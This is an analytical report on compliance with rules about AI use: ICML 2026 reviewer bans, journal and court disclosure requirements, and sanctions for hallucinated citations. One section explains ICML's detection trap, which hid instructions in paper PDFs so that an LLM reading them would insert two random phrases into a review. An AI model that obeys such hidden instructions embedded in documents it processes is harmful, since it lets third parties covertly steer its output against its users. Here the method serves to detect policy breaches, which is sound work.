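The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, almost four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. ICML's Policy A banned reviewers from using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, at any stage. The only exception was inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, explore related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or write the review.

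Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews, and the organisers could discipline them for hallucinated content. Policy B therefore combined a responsibility rule with several bans.

The organisers offered two policies because reviewers disagreed. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that 74 past reviewers answered. About 40% strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. The survey also asked people who preferred Policy B what they would do under Policy A. The organisers concluded that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", although they put little trust in answers to a hypothetical question.

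Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, and did so for 29% of papers in the main track. Before reviewing began, 16% of reviewers asked for Policy A, 34% asked for Policy B, and half said they would accept either. The organisers did not impose Policy A's ban on anyone who had asked for Policy B. But authors who wanted Policy A for their own papers had to be willing to review under it too, so some may have accepted the ban without much enthusiasm.

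Each reviewer had one policy for all the papers they reviewed and saw a reminder of it beside each paper. To submit a review, they had to tick a box confirming that they had followed the policy. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", who had to review because they had submitted a paper of their own. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own submissions rejected.

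### What the hidden instructions caught

The organisers tried to detect reviewers who gave papers to a chatbot. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain that they hid instructions in each paper's PDF, where a program would read them but a person would not see them. The instructions told the program to put two particular phrases in the review. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance. A person then checked each suspicious review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation across all the Policy A reviews at 1 in 10,000.

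The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 Policy A reviewers, all of whom had agreed to the ban. They deleted the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the 398 reciprocal reviewers in the group. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

Policy A, the ban, applied to about 53,000 of roughly 87,000 reviews. The test flagged 1.5% of those covered reviews, a higher share than of all reviews. The share of people flagged was higher still. About 63% of reviewers, or some 11,300 people, worked under Policy A, and the 506 with flagged reviews were about 4.5% of them.

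Even 4.5% is a minimum, because the trap caught reviewers only if they uploaded the PDF, the program followed the hidden instructions, and they left both phrases in the review. In the organisers' trials, most AI models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. Reviewers could look for the phrases and delete them, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Someone who pasted their own notes into ChatGPT and asked for better English would have broken Policy A, but the trap could not have caught them.

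The organisers ran the same test on about 34,000 Policy B reviews, without punishing anyone, and it flagged 2.9%. The rate under the ban was about half that. This suggests that the ban discouraged some people, but most Policy B reviewers had asked to use AI, so the two groups would probably have behaved differently even under the same rule.

### The randomised comparison

Random assignment removes that difference between the groups. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include the conference's four programme chairs, reports an experiment that used it. The experiment randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. All of them had said they would accept either policy, and all of their assigned papers allowed Policy B.

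Kim and colleagues tested whether the ban changed what people did by running 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those under Policy B.

The gap of about 13 percentage points is more reliable than either figure alone. If Pangram wrongly flags some human writing as AI-generated, it should do so about equally often in both groups, so subtracting one figure from the other mostly cancels the error. The ban therefore changed behaviour, even among people who had no strong preference for it. But unless Pangram misclassified half of all human-written reviews, many people also broke the ban.

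A second experiment tested whether the ban mattered to authors. The organisers took the papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth of them (1,686) to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Papers that stayed under Policy B received reviews that were about 7% longer and that the senior researchers overseeing the process rated very slightly higher. Kim and colleagues found that length might explain about half of the difference in ratings. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the ratings did not differ between the two policies.

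So the ban made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted. That is weaker evidence that AI itself makes no difference, because many reviewers under the ban used AI and some under Policy B did not. If the ban changed how only 13 in every 100 reviews were written, as Pangram's figures suggest, and using AI raised the score a reviewer gave by 0.3 points, the two groups' average scores would differ by only about 0.04 points. The reviewer experiment could not have detected a difference that small, since its margin of error was about 0.07 points either way.

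The ratings measured how good a review looked to a senior researcher, and an AI-written review may look better than it is. Equal scores would also not satisfy an author who had insisted on Policy A because they did not want their unpublished paper fed to a chatbot.

### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026 the organisers invited reviewers to complete an anonymous survey, and 1,311 did. One question was whether they had used AI "at any point during the ICML 2026 review process". Of the 732 who said they had been under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) said yes.

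This figure may be too low because Kim and colleagues left out the reviewers whom the organisers had already caught. If 4.5% of Policy A reviewers were caught and 22.5% of the others also used AI, the total is about 26%. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Adjusting for the awards barely changed the result, but reviewers who broke the rules might also have been less willing to take part.

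Policy B reviewers broke their rules more often. Of 425 people, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade, such as brainstorming feedback or drafting part of the review. Others used AI in ways the policy did not clearly cover. About 41% had used AI to check whether a paper was technically correct, which could mean asking it to explain an equation or to find the paper's errors.

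| Measure | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews Pangram classified as human-written, random groups only | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| Reviewers who admitted any AI use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use their policy forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |

The survey figures are evidence against the idea that a moderate rule is easier to obey than a complete ban. Of the Policy A reviewers, 22.5% used AI for anything, so at most 22.5% asked it to help judge a paper, compared with at least 36.5% of the Policy B reviewers. Some respondents predicted this, calling permitted uses a "slippery slope" and arguing that people who are allowed to use AI a little will end up using it for the whole review. The comparison isn't a fair test, because most Policy B reviewers had asked for AI. Still, a court that wants to keep AI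 out of one part of a task may do better to forbid it for the whole task.

Policy B's responsibility rule also had mixed results. Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used AI, under either policy, how far they stood behind what they had written. About 83% stood behind every substantive claim, but the other 17% had doubts about at least some claims for which they were fully responsible. The researchers did not ask reviewers who had worked without AI, so it is unknown whether those reviewers would have had fewer doubts.

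When reviewers explained uses of AI they thought might have been inappropriate, many blamed the number of papers they had to review, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Clearer examples could reduce the uncertainty, but probably not the workload.

### Obedient reviewers and careless ones

On one reading of the ICML results, most people obeyed a ban they had accepted. More than three quarters of Policy A reviewers said they had not used AI. Across both policies, 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had avoided AI mentioned the rules, although many had other reasons too. Choosing the ban also seems to have made people more likely to obey it. Pangram classified as human-written 59% of reviews by people who had asked for Policy A, compared with 47% of reviews by those who would have accepted either policy and were put under the ban.

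The other reading is that the conference caught only careless reviewers. If the survey respondents were typical, roughly 2,400 Policy A reviewers used AI without getting caught, compared with the 506 who were caught. That means the trap caught about one offender in six. In Shavell's model, a penalty that reaches only one offender in six deters much less than its severity suggests, although losing a paper at a leading conference is a severe penalty for a young researcher.

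Both readings are partly right, because the ban changed what many people did, but the conference caught only a small part of those who broke it. Estimates of how many people broke it differ widely. The survey suggests that about a quarter of reviewers did so at least once, while Pangram's results suggest that AI had a part in up to half of the reviews. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap, so either many offenders avoided the survey or lied in it, or Pangram mistook a lot of human writing for AI. Saha and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that detectors often classify human-written reviews as AI-written after AI has polished them. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because polishing with AI also broke Policy A.

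The trap did not necessarily catch the worst offenders. A reviewer who read a paper closely, wrote a draft and uploaded both to ChatGPT for polishing could have their own paper rejected if the phrases appeared in the polished review. Someone who had AI write the whole review and then reworded it would probably go undetected. Some survey respondents objected that rules like this "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Many proposed instead holding reviewers responsible for what they sign and penalizing poor reviews.

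### A ban at ten cancer journals

The ICML experiment covers one review period, so it cannot show whether people keep obeying a ban. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, covers ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. They ran 29,544 reviewer comments through an AI-text detector, which their abstract does not name. The detector wrongly flagged only 4 of the 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release, but it could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that AI had translated or edited.

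Detections rose quickly in 2023. The journals then banned reviewers from using generative AI, and detections fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of the year. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but it is only 26%. They might have meant the share of comments flagged, but for that share to halve, the number of comments would have had to rise by almost half in a single quarter. The drop could also be due to chance, because the counts are so small.

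Detections then began to rise again at about the same pace as before. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 per quarter, almost double the figure from just before the ban. The ban thus had at most a brief effect on the trend. It might still have kept the numbers lower than they would have been without it, since AI use was growing quickly everywhere, but no similar group of journals without a ban was available for comparison. In the same year, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted to these journals, and the ban on reviewers did not apply to abstracts. But authors polishing abstracts for publication have different reasons to use AI from reviewers writing comments for editors.

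### Surveys of reviewers and office workers

Most other surveys do not ask directly whether people broke a ban. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) asked researchers in the physical sciences whether they had ever used AI to help review a paper, and 113 of 348 (32%) said yes. The most common use was improving the flow and grammar of a finished review, which many publishers permit if the reviewer discloses it.

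The second most common use, digesting or summarising an article under review, was more troubling. Forty-six people, or 13% of those who answered, had used AI this way. IOP Publishing points out that most publishers forbid reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. Although 32% had used AI, only six people had clearly delegated the work by uploading a whole article and asking for a report on it. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports a larger survey by the publisher Frontiers, which found that 53% of reviewers use AI, but that figure, like the 32%, mixes permitted and forbidden uses.

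Surveys of office workers address the question more directly. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports research by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office professionals had used AI tools at work that they thought their employer did not permit. The wording is good because it covers only uses that people believed were forbidden. But the 66% would include a worker who opened ChatGPT once as well as one who used it every day. Companies that sell workplace software also have a commercial interest in such findings.

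A much larger study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, 58% of the employees used AI at work, and almost half of these admitted to using it inappropriately. That would be a little over a quarter of all employees, close to ICML's figure. TechInformed reports that the breaches included uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT. Many of these workers may therefore have broken rules on how to use AI at companies that otherwise allowed it.

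Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* covers a survey of 1,017 American desk workers with degrees, all of whom had used AI in the past year. Of these, 28.3% said they would keep using it if their employer banned it, and another 14.5% said they might. People may behave differently under a real ban, and the survey left out workers who do not use AI and would find a ban easy to obey. Only 22% said their employer monitored AI use, so most would have had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

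### Reviewers compared with lawyers and therapists

Reviewers are in some ways like Reed, the lawyer in the invented example who had a chatbot write a witness statement. Both work alone and under time pressure, and the value of what they write depends on whose judgment or memory it records. Nobody can check in a database whether a reviewer really thought a paper was weak, or whether the neighbour was sure about the roof. If a quarter of reviewers broke a ban they had agreed to, a court should not assume that every lawyer will obey its own ban.

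Other differences could make the breach rate in courts higher or lower. ICML did not impose the ban on reviewers who had asked to use AI, whereas lawyers in New South Wales must follow the court's rules whatever they prefer, which suggests more breaches in court. But reviewers are mostly volunteers, and each ICML reviewer had about five papers to assess, while lawyers are usually paid for their time. Lawyers can also lose their licence for deceiving a court, which is worse than losing one paper. These differences suggest fewer breaches in court. The ICML experiment did not vary the penalty, so it cannot show how much a heavier one would change the breach rate.

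Courts would also find it harder than ICML did to catch people. ICML supplied the document that reviewers were likely to upload, so it could hide an instruction there. Reed works from notes of a conversation that the court has never seen, which leaves the court nowhere to hide one. If ICML caught only one offender in six with that advantage, a court that relies on opponents and chance discoveries will probably catch a smaller share.

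In clinical care, the comparison with peer review applies only to professionals. Nevada bars therapists from using AI in treating patients, but a therapist with a long patient list and a chatbot on their phone faces much the same temptation as an overworked reviewer. The peer-review evidence has little bearing on the bans that Illinois and Nevada place on companies, because companies cannot easily hide what they sell.

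## Do people declare AI use when a rule tells them to?

A rule that lets authors use AI if they declare it to the reader is a compromise between a ban and a plain responsibility rule. It should be easier to obey than ICML's ban on AI in reviews, because people can keep using AI and only have to add a sentence.

Courts want declarations to alert the reader, prompt someone to check the document, and create a record. Canada's Federal Court gives the alert as the main purpose in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024). In a video described in Schmitz's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (2024), Alan Diner, one of the court's judges, explained that law clerks and especially opposing lawyers could then check the document. The record becomes useful if the document turns out to be wrong, because a lawyer who denied using AI may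 have lied to the court as well as made a mistake.

### Three designs

Since September 2024, the federal court for northern Texas has required anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge can then ask which parts AI helped to prepare. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that they did not use generative AI for any part of it. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that the rule covers only briefs, so a self-represented plaintiff could not have broken it by using AI for a complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's claims.

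Canada's Federal Court wants the declaration in the document's first paragraph, and the declaration can identify the paragraphs that AI wrote. Authors must declare AI use when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", but not when it only suggested changes to a person's own text. Diner advised people to ask whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. On his reading, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after checking that every case is real. But a lawyer could easily have read the notice to mean that a list of cases was not co-authorship.

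In *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate stating whether its drafters used generative AI, so they cannot comply by saying nothing. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI drafted any of the language, they must also certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations are real. If a filing lacks the certificate, Wang may strike it out without considering its arguments, but the party can correct it and file again.

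| | Northern Texas | Federal Court of Canada | Wang's order in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Briefs | Most documents prepared for a case, but not expert reports | Every filing |
| Who must make a statement | People who used generative AI | People whose document contains AI-generated content | Everyone who helped draft the filing |
| What AI users must state | That they used it, and where if the judge asks | That they used it, for the whole document or for named paragraphs | That they used it, that a person reviewed the text, and that the citations are real |
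| What a missing statement means | The party has certified that it used no AI | Either there was nothing to declare or the party broke the rule | The party broke the rule |

The last row matters most for enforcement, because a clerk in Colorado can see when a certificate is missing. In Texas and Canada, a brief by someone who used no AI looks the same as one by someone who hid their AI use.

Wang's order covers AI used in "preparing" the filing, but her sample certificate of non-use covers only AI used to "draft" it. A lawyer who found cases with a chatbot but wrote every sentence personally could honestly sign the sample without telling the judge about the AI research.

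### A constitutional challenge

In April 2026, Wang ruled on a challenge to her own order in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*. The plaintiff argued that the order compelled him to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and violated his rights to due process and equal protection. He also argued that it intruded on work product, the confidential material prepared for a lawsuit, and that Wang was in effect legislating. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* quotes the short passage in which she rejected all these arguments as "without merit".

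The blog explains that courts already make parties state how many words a brief contains, whether they have sent it to the other side, and who paid for a brief from an outside group. These rules generally do not raise free-speech questions, and lawyers have very limited free-speech rights during court proceedings. An AI certificate also states a fact about the document, though an order to express a political opinion might be different.

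The work-product argument is better than the free-speech one. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes a similar objection to AI labels in general. Naming ChatGPT reveals almost nothing about a lawyer's strategy, but one of Wang's sample certificates also states that the client was told about the AI and agreed to its use, which discloses part of a private conversation. Lawyers do not have to use that wording, though. An order to hand over prompts would be much more intrusive, because a lawyer might have asked the AI how to hide the weakest point in the case.

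Wang's ruling does not bind other judges. Still, a declaration rule is more likely to fail because people ignore it than because a court strikes it down.

### Three or four declarations in a year

The Federal Court of Canada had received two declarations of AI use by November 2024, ten months after it first asked for them. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* gives the chief justice's count for the whole year as "only three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, or about one in 7,000. If AI had written part of just 1% of those filings, about 280 would have needed a declaration, and at most four of them, or 1.4%, had one.

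Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, saw three possible explanations: lawyers weren't using AI to draft, didn't know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. He later said that when speakers at conferences asked who was using AI, more than half the room raised their hands. This is weak evidence that lawyers use AI for court documents, since a lawyer who uses ChatGPT only for emails would raise a hand too. Still, more than four filings very likely contained text written by AI.

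Some people probably don't declare AI use because they don't know a rule requires it. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that only 19 of the 249 required parties to disclose AI use, and 167 had no AI policy. A lawyer who usually appears before those 167 has little reason to look for an AI policy.

The court tried to make declaring easier. In May 2024 it promised that a declaration would not, by itself, count against anyone, and that November it posted videos explaining when to declare. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that a year later there were still very few declarations. By then the court had begun to impose penalties, and in June 2025 it ordered an immigration lawyer who had not disclosed AI use to pay C$100 personally.

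The next month, in *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi*, Fothergill (2025) removed the motion documents of Munchang Choi, a self-represented litigant, from the court file and ordered him to pay C$500. Choi admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research. He had learned of the declaration rule in an earlier case, in which he had misrepresented more than 30 legal authorities, but he still had not filed a declaration when the judge ruled.

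In both cases, citations to non-existent decisions revealed the AI use. If the citations had been real, the court would probably never have asked about it. The declaration rule is therefore hardest to enforce against people who use AI carefully.

### 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers

Academic journals provide a much larger test. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking, and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI.

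He and Bu estimated AI use from the wording of the papers, because chatbots use some words much more often than people do. Their main method, maximum likelihood estimation, treats a batch of papers as a mixture in which a share α of the text comes from AI. It then finds the α that best explains the words in the batch. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 21% of those written by AI, and that 5% of a journal's abstracts contain it. The best estimate of α is 20%, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 21% is 5%. Using many words makes the estimate more reliable. The method cannot identify which papers in the batch used AI, or distinguish passages a chatbot wrote from passages it polished.

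AI writing grew quickly from 2023, and the growth rate did not differ significantly between journals with and without policies. This finding is mainly about disclosure rules, because 3,556 of the 3,585 journals with a policy required disclosure. Two allowed AI without disclosure, and only 27 banned authors from using it. He and Bu grouped all 3,585 journals together because there were too few bans to study separately.

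The similar growth does not show that disclosure rules failed, because under most of these rules authors may write with AI and are only asked to report it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so if a journal introduced one in late 2024, they still counted its 2023 papers as published under a policy.

He and Bu's count of disclosures is more relevant. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate was rising but was still only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They put the ratio of AI use to disclosure in that quarter at about 40 to 1, which is a rough figure because it compares a share of AI content with a share of papers.

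The search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask authors to put the statement elsewhere, such as just before the references or in a cover letter to the editor. The true number of disclosures must therefore be higher, though it would have to be many times higher to approach the amount of AI writing. About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, and those journals made up a similar share of all the journals studied. This suggests that authors were no more likely to disclose when a policy required it, although the papers He and Bu could search in full were not a representative sample.

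Disclosure is much more common in some fields. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both conferences had established disclosure policies. These policies may not explain the whole difference from He and Bu's results, because computer scientists tend to be more open about AI than other researchers and most of He and Bu's papers were older. Still, the figures show that authors do sometimes declare AI use.

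The content of the disclosures was less impressive. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers, who thought disclosure more necessary when AI proposed a hypothesis or created data than when it improved the prose, but authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. The researchers also expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP disclosures and 77% of the ICLR ones included no such statement. The main computer science societies' policies give no specific guidance on what a disclosure should contain, so authors can comply by writing a vague sentence about grammar.

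### Students who leave the form blank

Universities can ask about AI use on the coursework form itself, so students cannot easily claim that they never saw the question. Even so, at one UK business school, 74% of students left a compulsory declaration of AI use blank. Some may have used no AI and assumed that the declaration didn't apply to them. But recent UK surveys cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) found that the great majority of students use AI for assessed work, so many of those who left the declaration blank had probably used it.

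Students in such studies have given reasons for not declaring AI use, including fear of the consequences, unclear policies and inconsistent enforcement. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, investigated whether a policy's wording adds to the problem. They collected 694 policy documents from 101 US universities, identified nine common rules, and discussed them with 20 students and 20 teachers.

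One rule stated that "passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty", which could lead students to hide their AI use for fear of scrutiny. Another made students "accountable for any inaccurate, biased, or unethical content", which could encourage them to take ownership of the work and be more open about using AI. This supports responsibility rules, since students seem more willing to admit using a tool when the rule concerns the quality of the result.

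These were interviews, though, and people do not always act as they predict. The two rules differ in substance as well as tone, because the first describes an offence that a disclosure might help to prove. A student may even face contradictory rules. Mehreen and colleagues found a disclosure requirement in documents from 96 of the universities and a rule against generating any content with AI in documents from 91. Where both apply to the same essay, a student who declares generating content with AI admits to breaking the second rule.

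Teachers complained instead that brief disclosures, though manageable for students, gave too little information to judge what the AI had contributed. A longer form would provide more, but students might be less willing to complete it.

### The cost of admitting it

People who expect a declaration to hurt them have some evidence for this. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The effect appeared whether or not participants already suspected AI use, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, because participants saw the work as a less proper way of doing the job. Trust fell less among people with positive views of AI, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026).

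Later experiments have been less consistent. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites studies that found similar penalties in news, but one on advertising found effects in both directions. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite work by Akpinar and colleagues in which a disclosure on a research abstract made readers trust it more, apparently because they no longer had to guess who had written it. Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts that a person had written and AI had edited.

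The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked sources more often with either. If judges and opposing lawyers react the same way, a single line like the one required in Texas could prompt a check without greatly reducing trust in its author. That is a big assumption to make from a study of 40 news readers, which could easily have missed a modest loss of trust from the one-line version.

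### Honest users and silent ones

Critics argue that declarations are useless if honest users suffer for making them and dishonest users say nothing. The incentives support this argument. Suppose that Reed, the lawyer in the invented example, expects a declaration to do harm worth c dollars through lost trust and extra questions. If Reed hides the AI use, the court will discover it with probability q and impose a penalty F. A purely self-interested Reed declares only if c is less than q × F. With a one-in-fifty chance of discovery and the C$100 penalty from Canada, q × F is C$2, and almost any embarrassment would outweigh that.

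Careful users are the least likely to be caught if they don't declare AI use, because their documents contain no false citations to reveal it. Careless users are more likely to be caught, but a false citation is already a serious wrong, and failing to declare AI use adds little to it. A Texas case fits this pattern. Javier Perez, a Dallas lawyer named in Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025), used ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions and then put 11 invented quotations into his client's sworn declaration. The other side noticed that the quotations were not real.

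In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that Perez, by saying nothing about AI, had falsely certified that he had not used it. The judge ordered Perez to pay the other side's costs of preparing its reply and to take two hours of training on AI. But he imposed those penalties under Rule 11 for the false quotations, so Perez might well have received the same penalties in a court with no disclosure rule.

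A court that promises not to hold a declaration against anyone, as the Federal Court does, lowers c only partly. The promise does not bind the opposing lawyer, who may search the document harder for mistakes, or the client, who may ask why the bill is so high. Macintosh Zheng argues that admitting AI use should never leave a party worse off than staying silent. Courts cannot fully guarantee that, because a declaration is partly meant to make the other side check more carefully.

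Colorado's approach is more promising because people who want to hide AI use must sign a false statement. Some people who would omit a disclosure will not lie outright, though others will, as some ICML reviewers did when they falsely confirmed that they had obeyed the conference's ban. No count of the certificates filed under Wang's order appears to be public, so nobody outside the court can tell how many people admit to using AI.

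A document can contain serious errors even when its certificate truthfully discloses AI use. Nonnie Berg, who was representing herself in an employment case against United Airlines, filed one motion without the certificate. In another, she disclosed that she had used AI and stated that she had reviewed the document for "accuracy and completeness". In *Berg v. United Airlines, Inc*, Wang found that the second motion cited two non-existent cases and misrepresented a real one. Either Berg had not reviewed the motion or her review had missed these errors.

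Rare declarations can also mislead readers. Crampton hoped that a declaration would make the other side check each citation instead of assuming it was sound. But an opponent who checked only declared documents would have checked just three or four of the Federal Court's filings in 2024. Opponents have to check undeclared documents too, and once they do, a declaration adds little to what they learn about the citations.

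The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite instead of disclosing AI use. Court software would then reject any citation without a matching copy. This would stop many honest mistakes, but the article's claim that nobody can produce a copy of an invented case is too strong. In *Mata v Avianca*, the lawyer filed ChatGPT's account of cases that did not exist.

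The critics' argument is weaker for evidence that can't be checked against a database. Checking citations would not tell the roofer's lawyer that a chatbot wrote the neighbour's witness statement. If Reed declares this, the lawyer knows to ask in court which words were the neighbour's own and how certain the neighbour was that the cover had come off by Tuesday.

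## Do verification duties and penalties reduce errors?

A declaration of AI use may prompt a reader to check a document, while a verification duty requires the author to check it first. Courts enforce that duty by penalizing false citations. The penalties reduce errors only if people who would otherwise file unchecked text decide that checking is worth the time.

### When checking pays

In the usual economic model of deterrence, a person checks when checking costs less than the expected penalty it avoids. Suppose that checking costs c and cuts the probability of a false case from p₀ to p₁, which is above zero because checking does not catch every error. If opponents and judges notice a share q of false cases and the penalty is F, the person checks when c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × F.

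As in the earlier example, assume that an hour of checking costs Reed $200 and cuts the chance of a false case in the brief from 10% to 1%. Assume also that opponents and judges notice half of all false cases. Checking then lowers Reed's chance of being caught by 4.5 percentage points, so it saves money on average only if the penalty is more than about $4,400. With a $3,000 fine, checking would save Reed an average of $135, less than the $200 it costs. But if getting caught would also cost Reed $10,000 in lost clients, the average saving would be $585.

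Now suppose that the homeowner sues the roofer without a lawyer. The homeowner does not know where to find judgments, so checking the brief takes five hours, which costs $100 at $20 an hour. Checking cuts the chance of a false case from 30% to 10% rather than to zero, because the homeowner will miss some. If others again notice half of the false cases, checking lowers the chance of being caught by 10 percentage points. If judges only give warnings, the check saves no money. If one judge in 20 would instead dismiss the claim, which is worth $15,000, the average penalty is $750 and the check saves $75, which is still less than the $100 it costs.

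A heavier penalty could persuade the homeowner to check, but so could a free one-page guide. If the guide cut the checking time to two hours, the cost would fall to $40 and checking would be worthwhile. The guide could also warn that chatbots invent cases.

The model is a simplification. Most lawyers want to file accurate work even if no one would catch their errors, and a false citation can lose them the case. People also misjudge small risks, especially when they are short of time.

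### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of hallucination cases since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The quarterly count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters.

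Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated content. Most involve fake citations. It excludes cases where only an opponent alleged this, but includes some where the judge suspected AI use without confirming it. Many of the 2,334 entries record only a warning, not a penalty.

A false citation enters the database only if it survives the author's checks, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count can therefore fall for different reasons. Suppose that people file 20,000 AI-assisted documents in a quarter, that 5% contain a false citation, and that judges mention the false citations in 40% of those. The database gains 400 cases. A year later, people file 30,000 such documents, but the database gains only 300 cases. The error rate may have halved, leaving 750 documents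 with false citations, while judges still mention 40% of them. Or the error rate may be unchanged, leaving 1,500 such documents, while judges now mention only 20% of them.

The decisions also come long after the filings. William Ghiorso, an Oregon lawyer, filed a brief with at least 15 invented citations in November 2024, and the state's Court of Appeals ruled on them in March 2026 (Legal AI Governance's *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, 2026). In Delaware, a judge imposed $3,000 sanctions in November 2026 over a brief from the previous year (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A fall in decisions during 2026 therefore partly reflects what people filed in 2025.

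The counts for recent quarters will also grow, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. On 25 April 2026 his database held 1,352 cases, including some decided in April. By 23 November it held 1,406 decided in March or earlier, so he added more than 54 of these at least three weeks after the first quarter ended. If the third quarter gained 54 cases, it would reach 430, almost level with the second. It will probably gain fewer, because the November count came almost eight weeks after that quarter ended. The fall between the first and third quarters may well be real, but it is likely to shrink. The fourth-quarter figure is too recent to support any conclusion.

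A British count of false AI citations shows no fall. Matthew Lee, a barrister, had recorded 76 UK incidents by 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents, and some entries may concern the same judgment, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

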